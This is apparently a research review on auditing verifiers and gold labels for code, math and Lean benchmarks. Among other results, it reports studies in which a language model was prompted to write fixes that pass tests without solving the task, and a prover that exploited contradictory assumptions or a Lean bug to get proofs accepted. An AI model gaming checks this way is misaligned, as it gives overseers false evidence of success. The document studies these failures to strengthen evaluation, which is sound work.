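On LongMemEval, the experts reversed 34 of 1,300 verdicts, 18 of them false negatives and 16 false positives. On LoCoMo, they reversed 294 of 3,768, and 293 of those were false negatives. The same model judged both benchmarks. The published scores imply that its recall was 98.2% on LongMemEval and about 88% on LoCoMo, while its false-positive rate was 5.0% on LongMemEval and about 0.1% on LoCoMo, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

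Many of the false negatives came from differences in wording. The judge could treat "3" and "3 weddings" as different answers, and it sometimes failed to match "last week" to the date in the reference. Correcting the verdicts also reversed a ranking on LoCoMo. A rival system called NanoMemory originally scored 0.68 and a simple retrieval method scored 0.66. After the corrections, NanoMemory scored 0.72 and the retrieval method scored 0.74.

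The experts could see the judge's verdict while reviewing, so they may have missed some of its errors. The 294 reversals are also not independent, because twelve systems answered the same 314 LoCoMo questions and one awkwardly worded reference answer could cause an error for each system.

The judge in this review scored the finished systems and did not set the training reward. Yu and colleagues checked their reward judge, a different model, in a smaller study. Three experts scored 100 outputs from training without seeing the reward judge's scores, and a fourth settled the score when all three gave different ones. The reward judge matched the experts' score on 91% of outputs for faithfulness to the source and on 85% for usefulness. Both scales ran from 0 to 2, so some mismatches may have been differences of one point.

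### What relabelling costs

Few audits report how much expert time they took. In Dan and colleagues' audit, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. For the other audits, the number of reviews gives some idea of the effort. OpenAI's 2024 screening took about 5,100 task reviews, its re-audit of 138 tasks took at least 828, and the engineers' part of its SWE-Bench Pro audit took 1,430. The experts in the LazyMem study made about 15,200 judgments, but each compared a short answer with a reference, which usually takes far less time than reviewing a code change.

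Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the running example are software fixes, and auditors draw one in five from each group, which gives 112 accepted and 88 rejected outputs. If each output gets two labels and each review takes two hours, the experts would need 800 hours for the 400 reviews, before any adjudication. On average, the sample would contain only 4 of the verifier's 20 false positives and 12 of its 60 false negatives. Drawing more accepted outputs would catch more false positives, but it would require more hours or fewer rejected outputs.

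Models can do part of the relabelling. In the CyberGym audit, human experts judged the 107 tasks where the models disagreed and rechecked 90 of the 1,400 where the models agreed, so they examined 197 tasks instead of 1,507. This approach is reliable only if the recheck is large enough to reveal mistakes the models share.

### Why screened tasks failed a second review

All 82 of the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in February 2026 had passed review by three developers in 2024. The re-audit covered 138 tasks that a strong model struggled with, so its 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark of 500. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

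This is partly because so many of the original tasks were faulty. If 1,000 of the 1,699 tasks were faulty, and each of the three hypothetical developers noticed 60% of real faults, 64 faulty tasks and about 510 sound ones would pass under the worst-rating rule. Faulty tasks would then make up 11% of those that passed. The share would be higher if some faults were hard for all three developers to see.

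Readers can easily overlook some faults until someone writes a reasonable solution and the test rejects it. Dan and colleagues used one automated audit that compared instructions with tests, and another that examined the failed attempts of strong AI agents. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. In one of them, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as Sample.app, but the hidden test required Sample.

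The later reviewers may also have been stricter. The 2024 screening kept tasks rated 1, meaning a minor fault, and a reviewer in 2026 could reasonably have judged that fault more harshly. METR's maintainers, after all, rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged.

Aggarwal and Hu used two models to find over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then checked the models' judgments by rerunning failed fixes. The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. A model then loosened the tests for these tasks, changing only requirements that it thought the description left open. Of 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither of the first two models had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. Loosened tests can let wrong fixes through, so 61% probably overstates the share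 of rejected fixes that were correct. The difference between the two groups still suggests that many of the flagged tests were unfair.

METR found far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid fixes for only one task. METR had not chosen these fixes at random or for their difficulty, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's figure for hard tasks. It shows that the measured rate of wrongful rejections depends heavily on which rejected outputs the experts review.

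An expert label records that an output or task passed a specific review, by a given method and on a given date. Auditors should reserve part of their budget to re-review a random sample, including cases where the first annotators agreed. For software, the second review should include a new attempt at the task, because another reading may miss the same faults as the first.

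## When can stronger tests and executed code supply the gold labels?

For software, auditors can settle many labels by running code instead of asking an expert to read it. They can run an output against a larger set of tests, compare its behaviour with the gold patch's (the reference fix that comes with a software task), or build a single case that exposes an error. Other people can rerun the code and check the result, which they can't do with an expert's opinion. But a run shows only what a program did with the inputs it received. Someone still has to decide what the program should have done, and several published audits made mistakes at that step.

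### What a run can prove

A single case can expose either kind of verifier error. If the tests reject a reasonable alternative fix, called a witness, they reject correct work. A counterexample is an input on which an accepted program gives a wrong result, so it shows that the verifier accepted incorrect work.

| Method | What a run can prove | What still needs judgment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
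| Larger test suite | The program gives an unexpected result on a listed input | Whether the expected result is right and the task allows the input | Faults on inputs outside the suite |
| Comparison with the gold patch | The two programs behave differently | Whether the task permits the difference | Faults that both programs share, and inputs nobody chose |
| Witness | The tests reject a particular alternative fix | Whether that fix is reasonable | Unfair tests for which nobody writes a witness |
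| Counterexample | An accepted program gives a particular result | Whether that result is wrong | Wrong programs for which nobody finds the input |

All of these methods can prove that a program is wrong more easily than they can prove it is right. One bad result is enough to show a fault, provided the expected result is right, but good results only show that the program works on the inputs tested. A "correct" label from execution therefore means that nobody has found a fault yet.

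Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies and found that labels such as "correct" and "resolved" can rest on very different evidence. They recommend recording five things with each label: where the tests came from and who saw them, which behaviours they cover, where the expected results came from, whether the run worked properly, and how people settled disputes. Auditors can easily overlook whether the run worked properly. For example, one early evaluation of repairs to the PHP interpreter used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests.

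### Larger test suites

MBPP+, the extended version of the MBPP exercises, comes from EvalPlus, a framework introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus collects test inputs from a language model and automatically alters them to produce many more. Its first extended suite, HumanEval+, caught many wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests had accepted. A version of HumanEval+ 47 times smaller was about as effective, so the number of tests is a poor measure of a suite's strength.

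Generated inputs don't come with expected results, so MBPP+ gets them by running the dataset's own reference solution. A mistake in that solution becomes a mistake in the tests. Adding more inputs doesn't fix this, because their expected results come from the same solution.

A larger suite may also leave out the original tests. Zhang found that MBPP and MBPP+ have no test in common for 313 of 378 exercises. When Zhang trained models on the extra tests alone, 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests failed the original ones. EvalPlus's official scoring requires a program to pass both sets, and auditors who take gold labels from an extended suite should require the same.

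### The audit of 2,821 MBPP programs

In a July 2026 study, Zhang examined the stronger tests as sceptically as the weaker ones. An audit using MBPP+ as the gold standard would have counted all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests as false positives.

Zhang first tried to validate the labels by checking samples, but both checks failed. In the first, a blind review of 24 programs, the scoring software had worked correctly on all 24, but 8 of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. Zhang then drew 20 programs already classed as truly wrong, and the evidence overturned 6 of those verdicts. This second check had only about a 1% chance of passing under the numbers in the study's own plan, which Zhang recorded as a design error. Any later check had to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels were sound.

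The samples came from only five exercises, so their error rates could not stand for the whole collection. Zhang stopped sampling and classified all 2,821 programs under the written, signed rules. This was feasible because one ruling about a faulty test could settle dozens of programs. A program kept the label "wrong" unless its failure had one of four other causes:

- The expected result was wrong. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution has a bug, so the tests expect 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1. For this exercise, 48 of the 102 extra tests demand answers that a correct program does not give.
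- The task did not allow the input. An exercise on sums of squares requires whole numbers, but three of its tests supply values such as 1000000.0, which crash correct programs. Zhang excused all 97 programs in this group.
- The tests enforced an unstated convention. An exercise asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter, and the reference solution adds a condition on the remaining letters. This excused another 73 programs.
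- The program was correct but too slow for the largest inputs.

The rules also covered inputs for which a task doesn't specify the correct output. One exercise asks whether the brackets in an expression balance, and an extra test supplies an empty expression. Of the 81 programs that failed this test, 60 failed no others, and Zhang excused them. The remaining 21 failed other tests too and were still labelled wrong.

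As the rules covered more faults in the tests, the share of programs confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% (1,942 programs) to 59.91% (1,690) and then to 47.57% (1,342). Zhang designed the process so that a new rule could only remove programs from the confirmed-wrong group. This guards against exaggerating how much wrong code the original tests rewarded, but it makes the process less suitable for producing neutral gold labels, because no step looks for programs removed by mistake. For example, if every training run fails the extra tests on an exercise, the tests may be broken, but the runs may also have produced code based on the same misreading of the task.

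The confirmed share of 47.57% has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs cluster by exercise. The share is 80.8% when averaged over exercises instead of programs. So the extra tests were right about most programs on most exercises, and a minority of exercises with faulty tests produced much of the error. The confirmed shares for two other model families were 45.4% and 62.8%, although Zhang examined the programs behind the 62.8% least thoroughly.

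In the running example, the verifier accepts 560 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose a larger suite catches all 20, but only 47.57% of the outputs it rejects are wrong. The suite would then reject about 42 of the 560, making the verifier's precision appear to be 92.5% instead of 96.4%.

### Comparing behaviour with the gold patch

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. In an audit, the two programs are the model's output and the gold patch. This requires choosing the inputs but not writing down the expected results.

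Rajan used this method to correct an earlier result. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model had tried to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Of its 127 fixes, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks, so the first version of the paper reported that a wrong fix could pass the tests for 28.6% of the tasks. Rajan later compared the 25 fixes with the gold patches. Five matched the gold patch except for trivial differences in the text. For the other 20, a language model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each script twice on the gold patch, discarding any input that gave unstable results, and once on each fix. Two fixes behaved exactly like the gold patch and 18 differed.

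That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, the figure in the November 2026 version. On the other three tasks, the model had passed only by writing the reference fix. When Rajan repeated the attack with a newer model without showing it any of the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing fixes matched the gold patch. The model may have remembered them, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Or it may have arrived at the shortest working fix. Either way, a fix can be correct even if its author was trying to write a wrong one.

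The older figure is still cited, usually as 28.5%. Zhang quotes it, and Gupta and Joshi appear to cite the same figure for SWE-bench Verified.

Even 22.4% is the share of tasks that accept a fix with different behaviour, which is not always wrong behaviour. Rajan read the fixes and found clear evasions on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Only 4 tasks, or 8.2%, had a fix that differed from the gold patch on an input that the problem description mentions. (All these rates also depend on how capable the attacking model is.)

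Rajan's 873 accepted fixes from an open coding agent show how far apart "different" and "wrong" can be.

| Standard applied to the 873 accepted fixes | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the task describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer also judges the fix wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 fixes that differed on a described input, the reviewer judged 60 wrong, 18 unclear and 91 harmless. The harmless ones differed only in things like ordering, formatting or random draws. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and judged 32 others wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must object and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled these cases, but for 55 of the 60, Rajan's software produced a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong fix fails, which readers can rerun.

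Earlier studies of software fixes found rates of the same order. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 fixes in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests, and another study in which 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong.

### Differences that nobody records

A comparison can also miss a fault because the audit doesn't record the behaviour that would reveal it. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) studied repairs to robot navigation software. The grader compiles each repair, drives a simulated robot and compares recordings, such as the robot's speed and distance from the goal, with those from the reference repair. To test the grader, Tuzikov wrote 11 counterfeit repairs that hid a failure without fixing its cause, and 5 correct repairs that differed from the reference.

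The grader accepted all 16. Its rule checked whether each run fell within a tolerated range. Tuzikov then applied a statistical test to the same recordings to check whether the repair's runs and the reference's runs came from the same distribution. The test rejected 4 of the 11 counterfeits and none of the correct repairs. A looser threshold rejected 7 counterfeits but also one correct repair.

No rule can distinguish two programs that leave identical recordings. One counterfeit accepted a new setting, reported success and then ignored the setting, with no difference in how the robot moved. Auditors can catch such a case only by recording more, such as the program's internal values. Ordinary software tests can usually inspect those values directly, but a test that checks only a return value cannot detect a fault in a file that the program wrote.

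### Witnesses in the SWE-Gym audit

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang who audited MBPP) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training software agents. Collections like this usually admit a task after checking only that its hidden tests fail on the original code and pass on the gold patch. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions, but not that they accept other correct fixes.

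The audit, published in November 2026, looked for unfair assertions, meaning individual checks inside a test that required information found in neither the task description nor the repository. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately rated every assertion in the tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it. Both models were given the gold patch but not told how often agents had solved the task.

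If either model flagged an assertion, two coding agents, one built on each model, each wrote a witness that followed the description but differed from the gold patch in the flagged detail. Each agent then ran the tests on its witness. A task received the verdict "rejects correct fixes" if a witness failed a flagged assertion and the agent that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the task. In one case, the description specified a warning for pandas users who called a function in an outdated way. The hidden test required the exact wording of the original project's warning, so both witnesses failed.

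Of the 2,001 tasks that the models rated, 1,091 (55%) received the verdict. The models disagreed or were unsure on 374 tasks, so each reviewed the other's witness and they debated. The debate cleared 171 of these tasks. Both models upheld 963 of the 1,091 verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. One contested task described a bug with zero-dimensional arrays but illustrated its cause with a plain number. A witness that fixed only arrays failed a test on a plain number, and the models could not agree on whether the description covered that case.

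Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but whether it is reasonable remains an opinion, and in most cases each model judged only the witness it had written. Three findings still lend the verdicts some weight. For 810 tasks, separate witnesses from the two models failed the same test. The witnesses were also otherwise sound, since 98.3% of them passed every test of existing behaviour. Finally, when the auditors added the missing requirement to the descriptions of 154 tasks, agents' successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on average, compared with no change on 92 unaltered tasks. On one task, successes rose from zero to seven after the auditors added a sentence giving the required error message. Some of the overall gain may have come from extra help, because at least one added requirement also specified where the fix belonged.

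Two of the paper's authors checked a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that the task left the required detail open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. If the same share held for all 1,091 verdicts, about 800 would be upheld, and the 55% would fall to 40%. The 40% figure is probably too low, because only 8 of the 45 assertions came from tasks that the base model never solved, and the checkers upheld all 8. Such tasks received the verdict far more often than others, so a representative sample would contain more of them.

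The audit also checked for unfair assertions that the models had missed. Of 79 cleared tasks chosen at random for witnesses and debate, only 2 received the verdict. This is reassuring, but the same two models made the second judgment, so the check would not reveal faults that both tend to overlook.

The models cost at least $1.30 per audited task, not counting the GPT agent's runs. Execution changed relatively few verdicts. Claude's rating alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, although those ratings also determined which tasks went on to execution.

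### Counterexamples in the SWE-Gym audit

To find wrong fixes that pass, Zhang and colleagues took 1,854 distinct fixes that had passed the tests on audited tasks. Both models labelled each fix without seeing the tests or the gold patch. A fix counted as a false positive only if both models labelled it wrong and it broke something that had worked before, meaning that a script gave the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different output on the fix.

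This rule confirmed 484 false positives, or 26.1% of the passing fixes. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models labelled the remaining 36.6% correct. The undetermined group includes 172 fixes that both models labelled wrong, but no script supplied the evidence. It probably also contains many incomplete fixes. If a fix leaves part of the reported bug in place, the gold patch and the original code behave differently on that part, so the rule cannot count it.

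The two human checkers also examined 15 of the confirmed false positives. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. Scaling 26.1% by 10/15 and 12/15 gives 17.4% and 20.9%, and sampling error from such a small sample widens the range to roughly 11% to 24%. The checkers probably rejected some cases because a script can prove that behaviour changed but not that the change matters.

Those figures cover only the fixes that the audit had confirmed as wrong. Each checker also judged 1 of 15 fixes from the "correct" group to be wrong, which would add about 2.4 percentage points. The share of wrong fixes among all 1,854 would then be about 20% if every undetermined fix is correct, and about 61% if every one is wrong. The 26.1% therefore works neither as a firm minimum nor as an estimate of the total. A verifier audit that needs a false-positive rate would have to send at least a sample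 of the undetermined fixes to experts. (Models trained on the audited tasks did somewhat better on new ones, but that does not settle which individual labels were right.)

### Turning counterexamples into new tests

Once auditors have a counterexample, they can add it to the test suite, where it may catch other wrong programs. A useful new test passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong fix. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would reject the wrong fixes from the attack, then ran them on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, so gold labels based on them would have marked the gold patch itself as wrong. The faults Rajan traced were ordinary, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument or a check that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

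A model judge did not reliably catch the bad tests. Across four versions of the procedure, 61 of the tests it labelled as blocking a wrong fix could be checked by execution, and only 31 of those labels were correct. Of the other tests, 14 failed on the gold patch and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the wrong fix. In the version without a prior check on the gold patch, the judge labelled 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

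Rajan's own software had two faults that produced no error message. First, it read fixes from a results file that a later run had regenerated, so 19 of the 20 fixes the test writer was targeting were not the ones that had passed. Second, when only part of a patch fitted, it applied that part, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A log of exactly which code ran would expose both faults.

A test can pass on the gold patch and still reject every other correct fix, so Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it also passed on every accepted fix that they had not labelled a false positive. This left 493 tests, which rejected 264 of the 484 false positives. They could add no tests for 81 tasks, most often because every passing fix apart from the gold patch was a false positive, so they had no second correct fix to show that a new test was fair.

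### When the gold patch is a poor standard

All of these methods rely on the gold patch at some point, but the gold patch can be a poor standard. It may be wrong, like the MBPP solution that miscounts capital letters. It may also follow the task description less closely than the agent's fix does, as in 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer called harmless.

The gold patch may also do more than the task asks. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check that specific change, not to set a standard that any solution could meet. One SWE-Gym task asked for one function to split its results into pages, but the gold patch and tests also covered a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the description asked and failed only the test of the second function. In another collection, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work from the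 same pull request, so a patch that ignored the reported problem could pass.

Many tasks have several good solutions. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 fixes judged correct, 45 of which differed in their text from the developers' own. Some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. How much correct solutions can vary depends on where the task came from. In Rajan's audit, the coding agent's data came from tasks made by inserting a small bug, so the gold patch simply reverses it. In that data, 41% of accepted fixes differed from the gold patch only on inputs that the description does not mention. The figure was 59% in a second collection, where the gold patches were real feature changes. A comparison with the gold patch is therefore better evidence for inserted bugs than for new features.

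Even a correct reference solution's stored results can become outdated. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of scientific programming problems, reran the reference solutions and regenerated their expected results. In five subproblems, the results changed even though the code was identical, because newer versions of the surrounding software computed different values. Auditors should rerun the gold patch in the environment where the outputs will run instead of relying on stored results.

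Some auditors screen the official tests before using them as a reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of test-writing ability, used a language model to score each task's official tests from 0 to 100 for qualities such as relevance and freedom from implementation details, and people reviewed the outcomes. Only tasks that scored at least 80 could supply gold labels. This kept 461 of 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose tests come from pull requests, and 110 of 113 from DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the tasks from scratch.

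Screening reduces the number of bad references, but it doesn't show why a particular output and the gold patch disagree. When they do, the auditor should first check whether the task allows the input, and then whether the description or the repository determines the result. If either does, the output may be right and the gold patch wrong. If neither does, the disagreement is no reason to label the output wrong, and the auditor should send the case to an expert or record it as "undetermined".

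## When can constructed answers and formal proofs supply the gold labels?

Auditors can sometimes get a gold label without judging a model's output. If they build a test case themselves, the way they built it may determine the correct verdict, and Xin calls such cases certified. A formal proof also avoids relying on opinion, because a small program checks every step of the argument. Both methods can give nearly certain labels, but for narrower questions than whether a policy's output is correct.

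### Rewriting a reference answer

If the answer key has \frac{1}{2}, the LaTeX for one half, and an auditor adds a full stop at the end, the answer still means one half. Any checker that rejects it has therefore produced a false negative, and nobody has to adjudicate. Two of the four checkers in Xin's audit rejected this variant.

If the key has 10,000 and the auditor changes it to 10,001 to make a test answer, that answer is wrong, so any acceptance is a false positive. One checker accepted it because its rule treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. If the key were 1,000,000, the checker would accept any number within 100 of it.

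Software engineers call this technique metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that has a known effect on the right result, then check whether the program's result changes as expected. Researchers usually use it to test the language model, but Xin used it to test the grader. Each reference answer yields many test cases, and the procedure runs on ordinary processors without annotators.

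The label establishes with certainty only whether the variant means the same as the reference answer, so a certified case won't reveal an error in the reference answer. The correct label can also depend on the task's wording. Xin counts an unreduced fraction such as 12/36 as equivalent to 1/3, but under the rule that Liu and colleagues use, 12/36 would be an error if the task was to simplify.

The rewriting also has to follow a fixed rule. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write equivalent variants of answers, and then needed other models' judgments to confirm that the variants were still correct, so those labels are not certified.

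### Four checkers and 307,420 verdicts

Xin applied 43 transformations of 14 types to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers use Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, with one set up for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third tidies the text of both answers and compares the strings. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

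Some variants have no certain verdict. Whether a checker should accept an answer with a unit attached, or with "The answer is" in front, depends on what its designers built it to do. Xin reports these cases separately and never counts them as errors. Xin also scored each checker only on the types of answer within its intended scope, which are listed in a contract matrix. Set notation is outside the string comparison's scope, for example, so Xin does not count its rejection of all 634 rewritten sets against it.

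| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted, within its scope | Accepted, out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The matrix leaves out different cases for different checkers, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% does not compare them on identical inputs, although Xin describes it that way. The last column adds those cases back, using the rejection rates Xin gives for out-of-scope types, and the string comparison no longer leads. A developer looking for bugs needs the figures without those cases, but the figures that include them are more relevant to a reward audit, because a policy whose correct answer falls outside the checker's scope still gets a reward of 0.

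The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so an audit that names only the library has not identified the verifier.

### Why a crash is not a correct rejection

The cascade accepted 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites. It returned no verdict on the rest, which included all the sets and all the unreduced fractions, because it failed to parse them.

A crash on a correct answer has the same effect as the timeouts discussed earlier, but a crash on a wrong answer can hide a fault. Suppose a checker crashes on 90 of 100 altered answers and accepts 5 of the other 10. If auditors count the crashes as rejections, the false-positive rate is 5%, even though the checker accepted half of the wrong answers it could parse. Repairing the parser later might then raise the rate sharply. Xin therefore also calculates error rates over the verdicts returned, reports the share of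 inputs that received a verdict, and writes "N/A" instead of 0% when no verdicts were returned.

### How often a policy meets the constructed cases

Certified cases can prove that an error exists and show what triggers it, but the overall error rate measured on them depends on how many cases of each type the auditor built. For example, the cascade accepted 16.0% of 1,287 off-by-one answers. It accepted all 206 with a key of 10,000 or more and none of the other 1,081, so the 16.0% is the share of answers in the test with keys that large.

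The finding about whitespace and punctuation has the same problem. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the equivalent rewrites that changed whitespace or punctuation and only about 2.8% of the others, so the weakness is real. But whitespace and punctuation changes made up half of all the equivalent rewrites, which helps explain why they caused 93.0% of that checker's failures. If only one correct answer in twenty varied in this way, these variations would cause about 41% of the failures, and the checker would reject about 4.5% of correct answers instead of 20.1%.

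The mix of answers can even change which checker ranks first. Xin wrote 2,000 of the reference answers because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the source datasets. Without them, the string comparison accepts 87.8% of rewrites within its scope and the cascade accepts 88.3%, which reverses their order, although Xin says the order is preserved.

In a follow-up study of real outputs, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Trailing whitespace was the main answer form in 1,723 groups (6.9%). Xin then scored the answers with four sets of matching rules and recalculated the advantages, the scores that make an answer more or less likely in training. For any two sets of rules, at most 0.83% of groups had an advantage whose sign differed. The constructed cases produced far more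 disagreement, but the two studies did not use the same four checkers, and rules that agree can share an error.

False-negative rates on constructed answers can be higher than the rate on real outputs, so they aren't the lower bound that Xin calls them in the first paper. For example, if a verifier rejects correct answers that end with a full stop, a policy that rarely ends answers that way will rarely lose reward to this error. Auditors can weight the rate for each type of case by how often the policy produces it, but they need a sample of real outputs to estimate those frequencies.

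### Correct answers among 226,000 rejections

Xu and colleagues collected real outputs by having a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each answer with the question and the reference answer. Only the 87,000 answers (38.5%) that both models judged correct were labelled "correct".

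These gold labels therefore rest on agreement between two models. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the answers labelled correct and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. That is good evidence that the 87,000 answers labelled correct are mostly right. The review did not cover the other 139,000 answers. Some of these are probably correct but were labelled incorrect because the two models did not agree, so the 38.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

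The figure is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract applies it to model-generated responses in general. In the running example, 60 of the 440 rejected outputs are correct, or 13.6%, while the verifier rejects 10% of correct outputs. Xu and colleagues' data, about a million answers, give a rough minimum for the share of correct answers that Prime Verifier rejects. If it had accepted every answer outside the rejected group and all of those were correct, it would have rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, or 10%. If fewer of the others were correct, the rate would be higher.

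The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xin's audit included answers that began with "The answer is", and three of the checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of them. But the audit classed these answers as dependent on the checker's scope, so they do not affect its headline rates. A constructed audit can leave out a common error by classing it this way, or because nobody thought to build the case.

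### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. When the policy's task is to prove a given Lean statement, the kernel's verdict is about as strong a gold label as auditors can get.

The surrounding software can still let errors through. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the search command `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A prover can also cite any axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, left in the problem file. Auditors should rerun proofs on a corrected version and list the axioms that each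 proof uses.

Most problems are first written in ordinary language, and a person or a model has to translate them into Lean. Lean's kernel cannot check this translation, called formalisation, and mistakes in it can make a statement too easy or impossible to prove.

One combinatorics problem concerns an infinite word with a shortest repeating period, N. An early Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period, but it did not exclude zero. In Lean, every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any statement followed from them. A model used this contradiction to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement did follow from its assumptions.

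In another problem, the claim is that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. For example, 2 has both forms, with a = 1 and b = 1. The Lean version used natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. With b = 1, Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0, and the formula gives 5. No value of b gives 2, so the formal statement is false and a correct solution could never have a Lean proof.

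A translation can also leave out part of the task. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but several Lean versions include only the inequality. An answer that proves only the inequality would then get the label "correct".

Experts can also misjudge a translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the assumption that the space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. The Lean statement is more general than the textbook's but still true, because the proof needs only a complement to one subspace. Every subspace of a vector space has a complement if we accept the axiom of choice, as Lean's main mathematical library does.

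### The audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automatic checks for common faults and ran them on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. One check flags subtraction on natural numbers unless it can prove that the result cannot fall below zero. Another searches small values for a counterexample.

The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which the paper counts 398 as mechanically proven. Neither number gives the share of faulty problems, because the versions overlap and one problem can trigger several checks. Most findings are only warnings. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark, ProverBench, and 13 were false alarms. The 398 proven findings also include different kinds of fault. Half of them (199) are axioms in ProverBench, which could let a prover cheat but do not show that a theorem is false. Another 79 are counterexamples, which do show that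 a theorem is false.

These automatic checks cannot determine whether a statement has the same meaning as the problem. Language models can be used for this, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen for their known faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the faults, but only 30% of the faults it reported were real.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two fairly small provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other two.

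### When no proof appears

Those provers still failed on most of the corrected statements, so a missing proof is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the prover may have stopped too soon. To certify an answer as wrong, auditors need a proof of the statement's negation, which also depends on a correct translation. Without a proof in either direction, the label should be "undetermined".

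*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to reward answers to ordinary mathematics problems. The system takes the policy's most common answer to a problem. A language model then writes up to eight Lean statements that combine the question with that answer. A second model checks whether the statements match the original and selects one, and a third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. If every attempt fails, the system treats the result as inconclusive and does not reward the answer for being popular.

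On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the system accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. For a language model judging the answers directly, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the system's wrong acceptances mainly to translation and to the matching check, since the kernel is sound. On a separate set of problems, the matching check had a precision of 87.7%, so about one in eight statements it passed did not match the problem. A mismatched statement can have a valid proof even when the policy's answer is wrong.

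This is useful as a reward but poor as a gold standard. If the same precision and recall held for the 1,000 outputs in the running example, the system would certify 528 of the 600 correct outputs and about 97 of the 400 wrong ones. The verifier under audit accepts only 20 wrong outputs, so the gold labels would contain nearly five times as many false acceptances as the verifier's verdicts.

Increasing the number of proof attempts from one to 16 raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90%, but precision stayed at around 85% because extra attempts don't correct a bad translation.

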